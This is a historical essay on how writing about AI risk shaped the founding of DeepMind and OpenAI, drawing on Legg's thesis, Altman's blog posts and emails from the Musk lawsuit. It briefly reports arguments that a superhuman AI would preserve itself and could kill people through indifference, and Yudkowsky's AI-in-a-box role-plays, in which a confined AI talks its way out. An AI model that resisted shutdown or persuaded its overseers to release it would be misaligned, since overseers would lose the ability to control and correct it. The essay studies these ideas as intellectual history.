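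The word "Friendly" shows that the founders were already thinking about what goals a superhuman machine would have. They saw this as part of building one, which they expected to do themselves. Over the following years, the danger became their main subject. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, still traces the institute's subject to Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, but gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. MIRI now wants people to stop developing AI altogether until someone has solved the alignment problem.

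Thiel began funding the institute in 2005, while its official purpose was still to create an AI. This fits his later account of what he was funding. In a 2022 talk at Stanford, he recalled that the institute's people had seen themselves as building the most important technology in history and making sure it was friendly. He said he realised around 2015 that they didn't seem to be working very hard on AGI any more, and that they had gone from transhumanists to Luddites in fifteen years. The institute had changed, but it had been writing mainly about danger for some years before he noticed.

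He has since become more hostile. In a 2024 podcast, which *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) transcribes in part, he said that he disliked effective altruists and Luddites but thought they were winning the arguments. In September 2025, he told an audience that this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to recordings that the Washington Post obtained and Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* describes. Thiel now has investments in AI and a reason to distance himself from Yudkowsky, but the tax forms support his account of 2005, so we shouldn't count his early donations as money for AI safety in its present sense.

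### How much a common cause explains

By 1993, Vinge had made every claim about superhuman intelligence in the labs' AGI narrative, and by 2005 Kurzweil had published them in a bestseller, with predicted dates. So a lab founder could have taken these claims from Kurzweil, and a safety advocate could have taken them from Vinge, without the founder or the advocate influencing the other.

If this explanation is right, some people should hold the movement's beliefs without getting them from safety advocates. Page and Son seem to be such people. Neither needed Yudkowsky to tell him that superhuman machines were coming, and Page apparently thought the real problem was fear of them. But neither man founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so these two examples are better evidence that the beliefs could spread without the safety community than that they did so at those labs.

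The movement's influence explains less of what the labs say about safety. Kurzweil also wrote about danger, particularly engineered viruses. He opposed giving up dangerous technologies because that would drive the work underground, and responsible scientists couldn't easily get the tools to defend against it. A lab could have borrowed that argument from him. But Yudkowsky's institute developed the more specific idea that the goals of the first superhuman machine could decide everything, so someone has to get them right beforehand. When a lab presents aligning AGI as part of its mission, the safety community is a much more likely source than Kurzweil.

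The Summits make the separation even harder. Without Yudkowsky's institute, the Summits would not have existed in the form they took, and DeepMind's founders would have needed another way to meet Thiel. But the Extropian list and Kurzweil's book would still have existed, and Singularity University probably would have too. If the institute had existed but never become alarmed about AI, the Summits would probably have gone ahead much as they did, because it started them as a forum for the singularity in general. As with Yudkowsky's talk in 2000, the relevant comparison removes only the alarm, and it suggests that the Summits are weak evidence that warnings about AI produced the labs' claims.

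The enthusiasts and the worriers separated their institutions only around 2013. The Singularity Institute sold its name and the Summit to Singularity University at the end of 2012, and renamed itself MIRI in 2013. By then DeepMind was more than two years old. When its founders were looking for money, the enthusiasts and the worriers still spoke at the same events and were often the same people.

### Are they one ideology?

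Some critics think the two sides never really separated. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) they argue that these movements share members, money and a dream of utopia through AGI that descends from twentieth-century eugenics. They place those who fear AGI and those who welcome it in the same bundle. They also argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything, and that researchers should build systems with defined purposes instead. Becker takes a related view in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation through technology, which he thinks reduces every problem to a technical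 one and is also profitable.

The evidence for overlap is strong. Nick Bostrom and Kurzweil joined the Singularity Institute's advisory board in 2004, and Thiel funded projects on both sides. There is also some evidence for the link to eugenics. *The Extropian Creed* quotes Moravec defending a comparison between failed reptilian species and the poorest people in society. But one man's remark is little evidence of what an effective altruist or an OpenAI engineer believes.

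James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that the acronym encourages something close to conspiracy thinking. They argued that it links people through acquaintances and shared interests and leaves out the left-wing tradition of hoping for technological progress. Members of the supposed bundle also want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence, and Thiel has compared people like Yudkowsky to the Antichrist.

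Gebru and Torres can answer that rival groups often share most of their beliefs. This is a good answer to the question of where the labs' claims came from, because the beliefs at issue are the shared ones. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil disagree about whether superhuman AI will kill us, but both expect it to arrive and to decide the future.

However, taking this shared creed seriously makes it harder to blame the labs' message on the people who fear AGI. Torres argued in Salon that without the "doomers" there would probably be no AGI race. But if belief in AGI belongs to a wider ideology that goes back to the Extropians, there would still have been Kurzweil at Google, Page with his hopes for digital life, and Son with his money. Some of them might have started the race later, or with different people.

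## Where did DeepMind's goal come from?

DeepMind is a good first test because in 2010 it had no larger AGI company to imitate. Of its three founders, Demis Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens, Shane Legg had studied the theory of intelligent machines and worried about where it led, and Mustafa Suleyman wanted to solve social problems. The people around Yudkowsky's institute provided a crucial introduction, some of the company's money and part of Legg's motive. They contributed much less to its research programme and almost nothing to its promise of scientific discovery.

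### Hassabis, from games to neuroscience

Hassabis wrote a program in 1988 that played the board game Othello on his home computer. It beat his younger brother, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI*. He was also one of the world's best chess players of his age, and at about sixteen he wrote the software for Theme Park, a computer game that sold millions of copies.

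Sebastian Mallaby tells this story in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis. He told the podcaster Ferriss, in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that Hassabis became determined to build superintelligence at about 17. That would have been around 1993, seven years before Yudkowsky co-founded his institute. In his late teens Hassabis read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and concluded from it that the brain computes, so a big enough computer should be able to do whatever a brain can.

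Much of this account depends on Hassabis's own memory, and he gave Mallaby generous access, but his career fits it. A year after leaving Cambridge, he started Elixir, a company that tried to put early AI into computer games. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis killed the company by demanding too much of its engineers. Hassabis then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London, hoping to learn from the brain how to build a general learning system. In O’Reilly's *Demis Hassabis*, a chapter from a book of interviews with AI researchers, he called games "just our training domain" for general algorithms that would later work on real problems.

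DeepMind's early slogan was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis seems to have meant it almost religiously. He told Mallaby that he read scientific papers until four in the morning and that understanding nature would bring him closer to what he would call God. He also asked Mallaby to read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy who saves humanity from aliens, because he identified with the boy. Identifying with him may help explain why Hassabis thinks his work will decide the future, but he read the novel at about 30, long after he had settled on AI.

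### Legg's formula for intelligence

Legg was the founder closest to the AI safety community. After working for Goertzel he took a doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter. Together, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the complaint that "nobody really knows what intelligence is" and tried to turn their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into mathematics. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, his thesis, gives the result as

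Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning whatever is taking the actions: a program, an animal or a person.
- μ is one environment, such as a game or a maze. It receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
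- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit halves it, so simple environments count most.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose a game of spotting simple patterns takes 20 bits to describe and chess takes 200. An agent that collects half the possible reward in the pattern game adds 2⁻²¹ to its score, while a perfect chess player adds only 2⁻²⁰⁰ for its chess. Legg accepted that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would therefore score below a trivial program that could only predict endless strings of zeros or ones. He admitted this ranking was counterintuitive, but he wanted to measure generality, which Deep Blue lacked.

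Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The agent with the highest possible score is essentially AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in the late 1990s and that would need infinite computing power. Legg therefore saw the formula as an ideal, and hoped researchers would find practical tests to approximate it.

DeepMind's first well-known system later resembled the formula in that one agent faced many environments. It learned to play a range of Atari video games from the images on the screen, with the score as its reward. Legg drew on Ray Solomonoff's 1960s work on prediction and on Hutter's extension of it, and the Swiss National Science Foundation paid for his research. The safety advocates were borrowing from this work. Legg reported that Yudkowsky's institute listed a paper by Hutter among its core readings, and that Nick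 Hay, a doctoral student associated with the institute, was examining whether AIXI could help in studying the safety of intelligent machines.

### What Legg thought about the danger

The last chapter of the thesis is about whether people could build superintelligent machines and whether they should. Legg estimated the brain's capacity at about 10¹⁶ operations a second by multiplying its 10¹⁴ synapses by 100 firings a second, and cited Moravec and Kurzweil for the figure. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 had reached 10¹⁵. He thought such machines might be close partly because of the singularity movement's calculations.

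Legg quoted Good's passage about an intelligence explosion when he discussed whether building superintelligent machines was a good idea. He argued that even a small probability of such machines in the foreseeable future justified preparing for them, because ethical thinking usually develops more slowly than technology. He called Yudkowsky's institute "perhaps the premier organisation" working on safe and beneficial AI, but noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal. He also named Bostrom among the notable people who had discussed the dangers. He concluded that careful preparation might avert disaster and could bring about an age of unprecedented prosperity.

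This passage is strong evidence that the safety community influenced one of DeepMind's founders, because it names the people involved and was written two years before the company existed. They had convinced Legg that somebody should prepare for superintelligence. But he didn't conclude that people should avoid building it, and nothing in the chapter would have discouraged him from trying.

After his doctorate, Legg moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. In 2009 he gave a lecture in London where, by Mallaby's account, he and Hassabis first bonded. Mallaby even says the lecture caused the founding of DeepMind. In it, Legg predicted that superintelligence would arrive around 2030, because computers were getting faster, data more plentiful and algorithms better. He then said that it might do things people couldn't control. Someone in the audience asked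 for the antidote. According to Mallaby, Legg repeats the question on the recording, "How do we stop it?", and giggles.

Mallaby thinks Legg laughed because annihilation is too absurd to contemplate. Legg also seems to have had no answer, and the following year he co-founded a company to build the thing he was describing. It is hard to say whether the danger or the forecast did more to bring Legg and Hassabis together. An undated listing on Upcoming for *Machine Super Intelligence*, another of Legg's talks from his time at the Gatsby Unit, has seven topics. The first six concern what intelligence is and how to build it, and the last is whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. If the 2009 lecture had similar proportions, Hassabis mostly heard a research plan from one of the few academics in London who shared his goal.

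### Suleyman's social aims

Suleyman had no background in AI research. He left Oxford at 19 to help set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims, later worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London, and knew Hassabis through Hassabis's younger brother. At DeepMind he ran the work of applying the company's research, including a project with British hospitals. He wanted technology to help with problems such as poor health care, and he took a strong interest in the ethics of AI. That interest could have come from his human rights work without any exposure to the idea of an intelligence explosion, so DeepMind's talk about responsibility may not all have come from Yudkowsky's circle.

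### Raising money in 2010

Hassabis struggled to raise money in Britain. His best prospect there was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who told Mallaby that AGI had a "deeply religious aspect" and amounted to finding God's algorithm. So in the summer of 2010 Hassabis and Legg went to San Francisco to speak at the Singularity Summit, Hassabis on using neuroscience as a guide to building AGI and Legg on measuring machine intelligence.

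Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, according to Hagey. Hassabis knew that Thiel had been a serious chess player, so he talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight instead of describing his company. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, and Hassabis made his pitch there.

Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, was doubtful about a company that refused to leave London. One of its partners, Luke Nosek, promised to fly over for the board meetings and got the deal through. Hagey gives the investment as $2.25 million. Mallaby rounds it to $2 million and says it bought half the company.

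Thiel told Mallaby that he saw Hassabis as a missionary, someone with one company in him. Nosek had enthusiastically backed SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and was looking for the next Musk. Both were betting on an unusual founder, and neither seems to have invested because AI was dangerous, although Thiel's interest in the singularity had led to his meeting Hassabis.

Jaan Tallinn, who had helped build Skype, became an early investor in DeepMind and an adviser to it for different reasons. In 2009, Yudkowsky's writing had convinced him that AI could be catastrophic. He probably wouldn't have invested without those warnings, and his investment gave him a hearing at the company.

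### How Hassabis alarmed Musk

Musk met Hassabis because Thiel's fund had invested in both of them. Over lunch in 2012, Musk said SpaceX was the most important project in the world, because people could escape to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that a hostile AI could build its own rocket and follow them. According to Mallaby, Musk was silent for a long time and then said he wanted to do AI too.

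In 2012 Musk, one of the most prominent people to warn about AI, heard an especially vivid warning from Hassabis, the head of an AI lab. This complicates the view that the labs learned about the danger from safety advocates. But Hassabis may not have thought of it independently, because by then he had worked with Legg for two years and spoken at the Singularity Institute's Summit. The worry may have passed from Yudkowsky to Legg, then to Hassabis and then to Musk, or Hassabis could have got it from science fiction.

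The conversation is also an unusually direct example of an attention hazard. Musk invested in DeepMind, he later said, to keep an eye on the technology. He then tried to buy the company, and when that failed he helped start a rival.

### The sale to Google

DeepMind soon needed more money than its first backers would provide. As the sums increased, Founders Fund's other partners kept asking what the product was. Hassabis told Mallaby that the question annoyed him, because AGI would transform every product. Founders Fund put some money into the third round but declined at the last minute to lead it.

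Google, led by Larry Page, was keen to buy DeepMind. To speed up the deal, Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, who said he would make AI central to Facebook. Hassabis then brought up augmented reality and 3-D printing, found Zuckerberg equally excited about those, and decided he wasn't serious about AI. Hassabis turned Musk down partly because Musk didn't have enough computers. Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for £400 million (about $650 million) and, according to Mallaby, then spent almost $1 billion a year on its research for a decade. Google's interest in AI owed little to safety advocates, and it supplied thousands of times as much money as the 2010 deal.

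The founders sold DeepMind on the condition that Google set up an ethics and safety board and not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In 2014 the company's best-known program played Atari games, so a board to oversee its dangers made sense only if the founders expected something far more powerful. Legg's thesis contains both that expectation and the idea that someone should prepare for it. The origin of the military condition is less clear, because many people object to autonomous weapons without believing in superintelligence. Google never published the names of the board's members, so outsiders can't tell whether the board restrained anything.

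### Would another investor have served?

Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis had no plan B, because nobody else was crazy enough to invest in an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away. If he is right, Yudkowsky's introduction was close to essential. But a biographer has some reason to dramatize the moment, and there are signs that Hassabis would have found money elsewhere. Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, also backed DeepMind before the sale to Google. Mallaby himself says that founders as committed as Hassabis never quit, however hard the work is. And money for AI became much easier to find after a neural network won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

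Without Thiel, DeepMind would probably have started later or grown more slowly in its first years. A delay of a year or two could have mattered, since the company might have missed hiring some of its early researchers. DeepMind's early history therefore did depend on the AI safety community, but more because of the meeting with Thiel than because of any warning about AI.

### How scientific is DeepMind's message?

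DeepMind presents AGI as a tool for science more than its rivals do. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis and his Google colleague James Manyika discuss what an ordinary computer can and can't model, and what the answer would reveal about reality. Hassabis suggests that most things in nature have a structure that a neural network could learn, and cites as evidence AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

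AlphaFold is also the best evidence that Hassabis means it. After two years DeepMind had the most accurate system in the world, and it could have stopped there if it had only wanted publicity. The head of the project wanted to declare victory and move on, but Hassabis wanted predictions accurate enough to help people design medicines. When the project's head said that was impossible, Hassabis replaced him. The new team succeeded by 2020, and the work later won a Nobel Prize.

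But the scientific pitch only explains what AGI would be for. It doesn't explain why Hassabis expects AGI soon, or why he thinks it will matter more than any other technology. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that the change would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and maybe ten times faster. Curiosity about nature also doesn't require being first, yet Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's book, describes the book's central thread as Hassabis's hope that DeepMind will be the first company to create AGI.

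Legg and Hassabis have made these larger claims since around the time DeepMind was founded. Legg was predicting superintelligence by about 2030 a year before the company existed, and in its first years Hassabis told impatient investors that they were funding the biggest invention in human history. So neither man adopted the AGI narrative to sell chatbots. Hassabis also boasted to Mallaby that DeepMind's first office was near the pedestrian crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He liked the location because "we are the new Manhattan Project".

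In June, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published a conversation in which Jonathan Levin asked Hassabis how the plan to solve intelligence was going. Hassabis said its broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well". But the pace had changed. Mallaby says that DeepMind barely worried about competitors until the end of 2022. When he visited just after ChatGPT's launch, Hassabis told him, "this is war". The pressure to hurry came from a rival lab, OpenAI, and whether safety advocates had any part in that depends on how OpenAI came to be in the race.

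## How much did OpenAI take from writing on AI risk?

Sam Altman and Elon Musk helped found OpenAI because they thought superhuman AI was coming and didn't want Google to build it first. Writers on AI risk had given them much of their reason to care who built it first, and Altman credited Nick Bostrom at the time. But Altman was interested in AGI before he worried about it, and the idea of responding by building it himself was his own. He still uses much of the risk writers' vocabulary, but his recent essays no longer discuss extinction.

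### Altman before and after Bostrom's book

In February 2014 Altman, who was about to become president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, published a blog post called "AI". He thought AGI might well not work, but that if it did, it would be the biggest development in technology ever. So he already held the most dramatic part of the labs' AGI narrative before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that July, though he didn't yet claim that AGI was near.

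Altman's hopes for AI were modest. In passages quoted by readers on frontpage, a copy of the discussion site Hacker News, he described the best outcome as one where computers "get really good at doing" and people get really good at thinking. He also wondered whether we should want conscious machines, which is a different worry from extinction. He could still have read work by safety advocates. Yudkowsky had been publishing online for more than a decade, and in 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI.

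A year later, Altman was much more worried. In *Technology predictions*, a 2015 blog post, he listed famous failed forecasts and ended with a view he attributed to many otherwise smart people, that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous". He had just explained why he disagreed in two posts called "Machine intelligence". He opened the first by calling such a machine "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

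He argued that the machine needn't be evil to wipe people out. It might not care about them either way, and kill them while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could make use of the resources that people are using. He compared this to washing our hands, which we do without wishing the bacteria any ill. He also argued that no one would have to program the machine to protect itself, since surviving helps with almost any goal. Software that improves itself, he wrote, might make slow progress for years and then suddenly become much more capable, although he allowed that the change might be too gradual to notice.

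This is largely Bostrom's argument, and Altman called Bostrom's "excellent book" the best thing he had seen on the subject. The argument is older than the book. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but that you are made of atoms it can use for something else. Altman borrowed from Yudkowsky more directly in the second post. He argued that people would be the weak link in any plan to confine a machine, and referred readers to "the AI-in-a-box thought experiments", role-plays in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked another player into letting him out.

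By early 2015 Altman, who ran Y Combinator, Silicon Valley's best-known start-up programme, was showing his drafts to people in the AI safety community. Three of the seven readers he thanked were from that circle: Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI; Holden Karnofsky, who was building up Open Philanthropy; and Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu, whom Altman thanked "especially". The other four included colleagues from Y Combinator and Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe.

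However, Altman's reasons for thinking that such a machine was possible came from elsewhere. He remembered his undergraduate adviser saying that brain research had made AI exciting again, because it suggested there might be only one algorithm to find. He was impressed by programs that could caption photographs, and by software that beat people at video games it had never seen before, as DeepMind's Atari system did. For a rough date, he suggested working out when computers could simulate 100 trillion synapses firing five times a second. That comes to 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is a twentieth of Shane Legg's figure and the same kind of estimate Moravec made in the 1990s. Altman might have written much the same on these points if Bostrom had never published, though probably without the alarm.

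### From a warning to a plan

In early 2015, Altman called for regulation. He wanted governments to watch any group making progress towards a superhuman machine, and to fund safety research. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no outside connection and get a person's approval for each step of a machine's self-improvement. He also wanted the first superhuman machine to have rules against harming humanity, though he admitted that nobody knew how to implement them.

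In June the Future of Life Institute (2015), which had organised the open letter that Musk and Sutskever signed, noted that Altman had talked of spending $100 billion on the risks of AI, about ten thousand times the size of the institute's own grant programme. It joked that it might be time to run Altman-for-president advertisements.

By then Altman had another plan. On 25 May he emailed Musk that he thought stopping humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not" possible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", which would give the technology to the world through a non-profit while paying its staff as a start-up would. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

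Altman's reasoning had four steps:

1. Nobody can stop people from building superhuman AI.
2. What happens with the first one will matter enormously.
3. So it matters who builds the first one.
4. Google will probably build it unless someone else does.

Vinge argued for step 1 in 1993, and Altman made a similar claim in another early post, "The Software Revolution", where he wrote that we can't try to stop technological progress. Step 4 was a judgement about the industry that anyone who had watched Google buy DeepMind could have made. Step 2 depends most on risk writing. Without that step, Google reaching AGI first would have been an ordinary commercial defeat for everyone else, and few people would have started a charity to prevent it.

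Writers on AI risk hadn't recommended this conclusion, but it follows quite naturally from their work if the reader is confident enough in himself. In his second "Machine intelligence" post, Altman had hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and he seems to have had little doubt that he was one of the good guys.

In June 2015 Altman told Musk that the mission would be to create "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, and that safety should be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy. Altman also suggested holding back a public letter on regulation until the project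 was under way. Musk agreed to all of these proposals.

### The launch and the Charter

The founders wrote the December 2015 announcement mainly to attract staff. Greg Brockman wanted it to appeal to researchers. Musk also wanted the public to root for them, but he told Altman that the whole point was to attract top talent. Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening, and both versions promised to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Neither opening mentioned AGI or extinction. The published announcement did mention human-level AI, and warned that it could do immense damage if built or used incorrectly.

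Bostrom had proposed a very similar aim in his book, whose "common good principle" holds that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity". But charities often promise to benefit humanity, so this resemblance alone is weak evidence that OpenAI took the aim from him. The other main idea in the launch drafts, that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and not belong to a few, was closer to Silicon Valley's libertarianism than to anything in Bostrom.

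The founders' plan to share their research brought them into conflict with some risk writers almost at once. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court papers, wrote to Musk that openness might increase the danger and sent him *Should AI Be Open?*, a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who was close to Yudkowsky's circle. Sutskever replied within the hour. He accepted that publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous if there was a "hard takeoff" (a very rapid jump to superhuman ability) and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He therefore thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, but he wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime because it helped with recruitment.

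This exchange is some of the best evidence of how the founders used the risk literature, because Sutskever was writing privately rather than for the public. He knew the technical term, restated Alexander's argument accurately and accepted it, then fitted it into a plan he already had.

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, took more from the risk writers. OpenAI's mission became ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", which is almost Bostrom's wording. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Like Gubrud's definition, and unlike Legg's, this depends on whether a machine could replace people. OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It wanted to avoid a late race that left no time for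 precautions, and Bostrom had argued that rival teams would cut back on safety in such a race. The promise is stronger evidence of influence than the mission's wording, because a company has little commercial reason to make it.

The founders had begun to soften their language by the following spring. In March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI's new for-profit arm, which gave the concern as AGI's "potential to cause rapid change". Machines pursuing badly specified goals were now one possible cause of that change, along with malicious people and an economy that grew out of control without improving anyone's life.

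### What lasted and what faded

OpenAI began writing publicly about the danger again in 2023, after ChatGPT had made it famous. In February Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which promised that OpenAI would operate "as if these risks are existential" and discussed whether a slow or a fast "takeoff" would be safer. He thanked Karnofsky and Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, among others, for reviewing drafts, so he was still asking MIRI for comments eight years after the "Machine intelligence" posts. Soares later published the comments he had given Altman and marked where the final text differed from the draft.

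In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought AI could exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. Partly because of existential risk, they proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the most advanced projects. That month Altman also signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

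Altman's essays since then have been much more cheerful. In "The Intelligence Age" (September 2024), he wrote that superintelligence might be possible in "a few thousand days". Fortune (2024) calculated that 2,000 to 5,000 days is about five and a half to almost fourteen years, which means roughly the 2030s. He based this on research results, writing that deep learning worked and "got predictably better with scale" (quoted in Lockwood's notes on the essay, *The Intelligence Age*).

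Altman (2025) published three essays on his blog in the first half of the year. In "Reflections" he wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning to superintelligence. In "Three Observations" he called AGI "a weakly defined term", and the dangers he discussed were authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance and a loss of balance between capital and labour. In "The Gentle Singularity" he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and described researchers' use of AI to improve AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

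Altman still uses the words AGI, superintelligence, takeoff, recursive self-improvement and alignment. But in 2015 he thought a machine with the wrong goals would probably be indifferent to us and might kill everyone. In "The Gentle Singularity" his example of misaligned AI is a social media feed that keeps people scrolling, though he tells readers to solve alignment before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He doesn't mention extinction in any of the three essays, and he ends the last one by hoping that we scale "uneventfully through superintelligence".

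Later interviews fit the same pattern. According to the summary of *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast *Conversations with Tyler*, Altman worries more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him as expecting superintelligent AI to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". The article connected his use of "singularity" with Kurzweil, which seems right because Altman's optimism now resembles Kurzweil's more than anything in Bostrom. However, Altman describes the singularity as already under way, long before the date Kurzweil predicted.

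Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have found that investors and customers dislike hearing about extinction. In 2015 he wrote that the good outcome was "not the default case". By 2025 he had seen ten years of AI systems that hadn't harmed anyone on that scale, and he was also running a very large company. The essays can't show whether the evidence or the business mattered more.

The table below grades the evidence for each borrowing. A citation means the writer named the source, and an acknowledgement means he thanked a person for help. Distinctive wording is a phrase he probably didn't invent independently, and a mere likeness is a similar idea he could have found in many places.

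| Date | What Altman or his co-founders wrote | Likely source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | AGI, if it works, will be the biggest development in technology | Unclear; perhaps AGI researchers or the singularity movement | Mere likeness |
| Early 2015 | A machine with other goals could wipe people out through indifference | Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky before him | Citation |
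| Early 2015 | People are the weak link in confining an AI "in a box" | Yudkowsky's role-plays | Distinctive wording |
| Early 2015 | Both "Machine intelligence" posts as a whole | Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Amodei | Acknowledgement |
| May 2015 | Nobody can stop AI, so someone other than Google should be first | Vinge's argument about competition, or Altman's own reasoning | Mere likeness |
| December 2015 | AI should benefit "humanity as a whole" | Bostrom's common good principle | Mere likeness |
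| January 2016 | Openness is dangerous if there is a "hard takeoff" | Alexander's blog post | Citation |
| April 2018 | AGI should benefit "all of humanity" | Bostrom's common good principle | Distinctive wording, though not very |
| April 2018 | OpenAI will help a safer project that is ahead of it | Bostrom on races between teams | Likeness to an unusual idea |
| February 2023 | OpenAI will treat the risks as existential | Soares, Karnofsky and other reviewers | Acknowledgement |
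| May 2023 | An international authority should inspect work on "superintelligence" | Bostrom's term; the model was nuclear inspection | Distinctive wording |
| June 2025 | AI research is a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement | Yudkowsky's usual term for the process behind Good's intelligence explosion | Distinctive wording |

The strongest evidence of borrowing is from 2015 and 2016, when OpenAI was new or didn't yet exist. The later borrowings are mostly terms, and by the 2020s Altman could have picked those up from his own staff.

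### What the lawsuit can show

The founding emails became public because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the charity he had funded. The case reached a jury in 2026. The exhibits are much more useful than the verdict for learning who convinced the founders that AGI was coming, because the jurors had to decide whether Musk had a valid legal claim.

Musk says OpenAI exists because of Larry Page. He says the two were close friends who talked about AI late into the night, and that he concluded Page wasn't taking safety seriously. Page called him a "specieist" for preferring people to digital life. Max Tegmark, who wasn't a litigant in the lawsuit, supports the main point in his account of an argument the two had at a party.

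The date of the quarrel is uncertain. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson places it in 2013, while newspaper accounts place it at Musk's birthday party in the summer of 2015. Altman first wrote to Musk about the project in May 2015, and Musk had agreed to the main terms by 24 June, a few days before his birthday. If the quarrel happened at that party, it didn't start OpenAI, though it may have made Musk more determined. Musk may also be remembering several arguments as one.

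Testimony from people with a stake in a case can be good evidence of who met whom, who offered money, and other things the other side would immediately have contradicted if they were false. It is much weaker evidence of motives. Musk and Altman agree that they founded OpenAI out of concern for humanity, but this counts for less than agreement between opponents usually does, because both benefit from the claim. It helps Musk by making the alleged betrayal look worse, and it helps Altman by making the company look better.

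Admissions that embarrass the writer are more convincing. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They compared this mistake to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. They had no obvious reason to invent either the admission or the comparison, which suggests that at least these two founders believed in AGI and took its dangers seriously even in private negotiations.

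### Google, dictators and ambition

Fear of Google appears in the emails from the beginning. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if it won "with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". By January 2018 he thought OpenAI was certain to fail relative to Google. He forwarded a suggestion by Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use it as its "cash cow".

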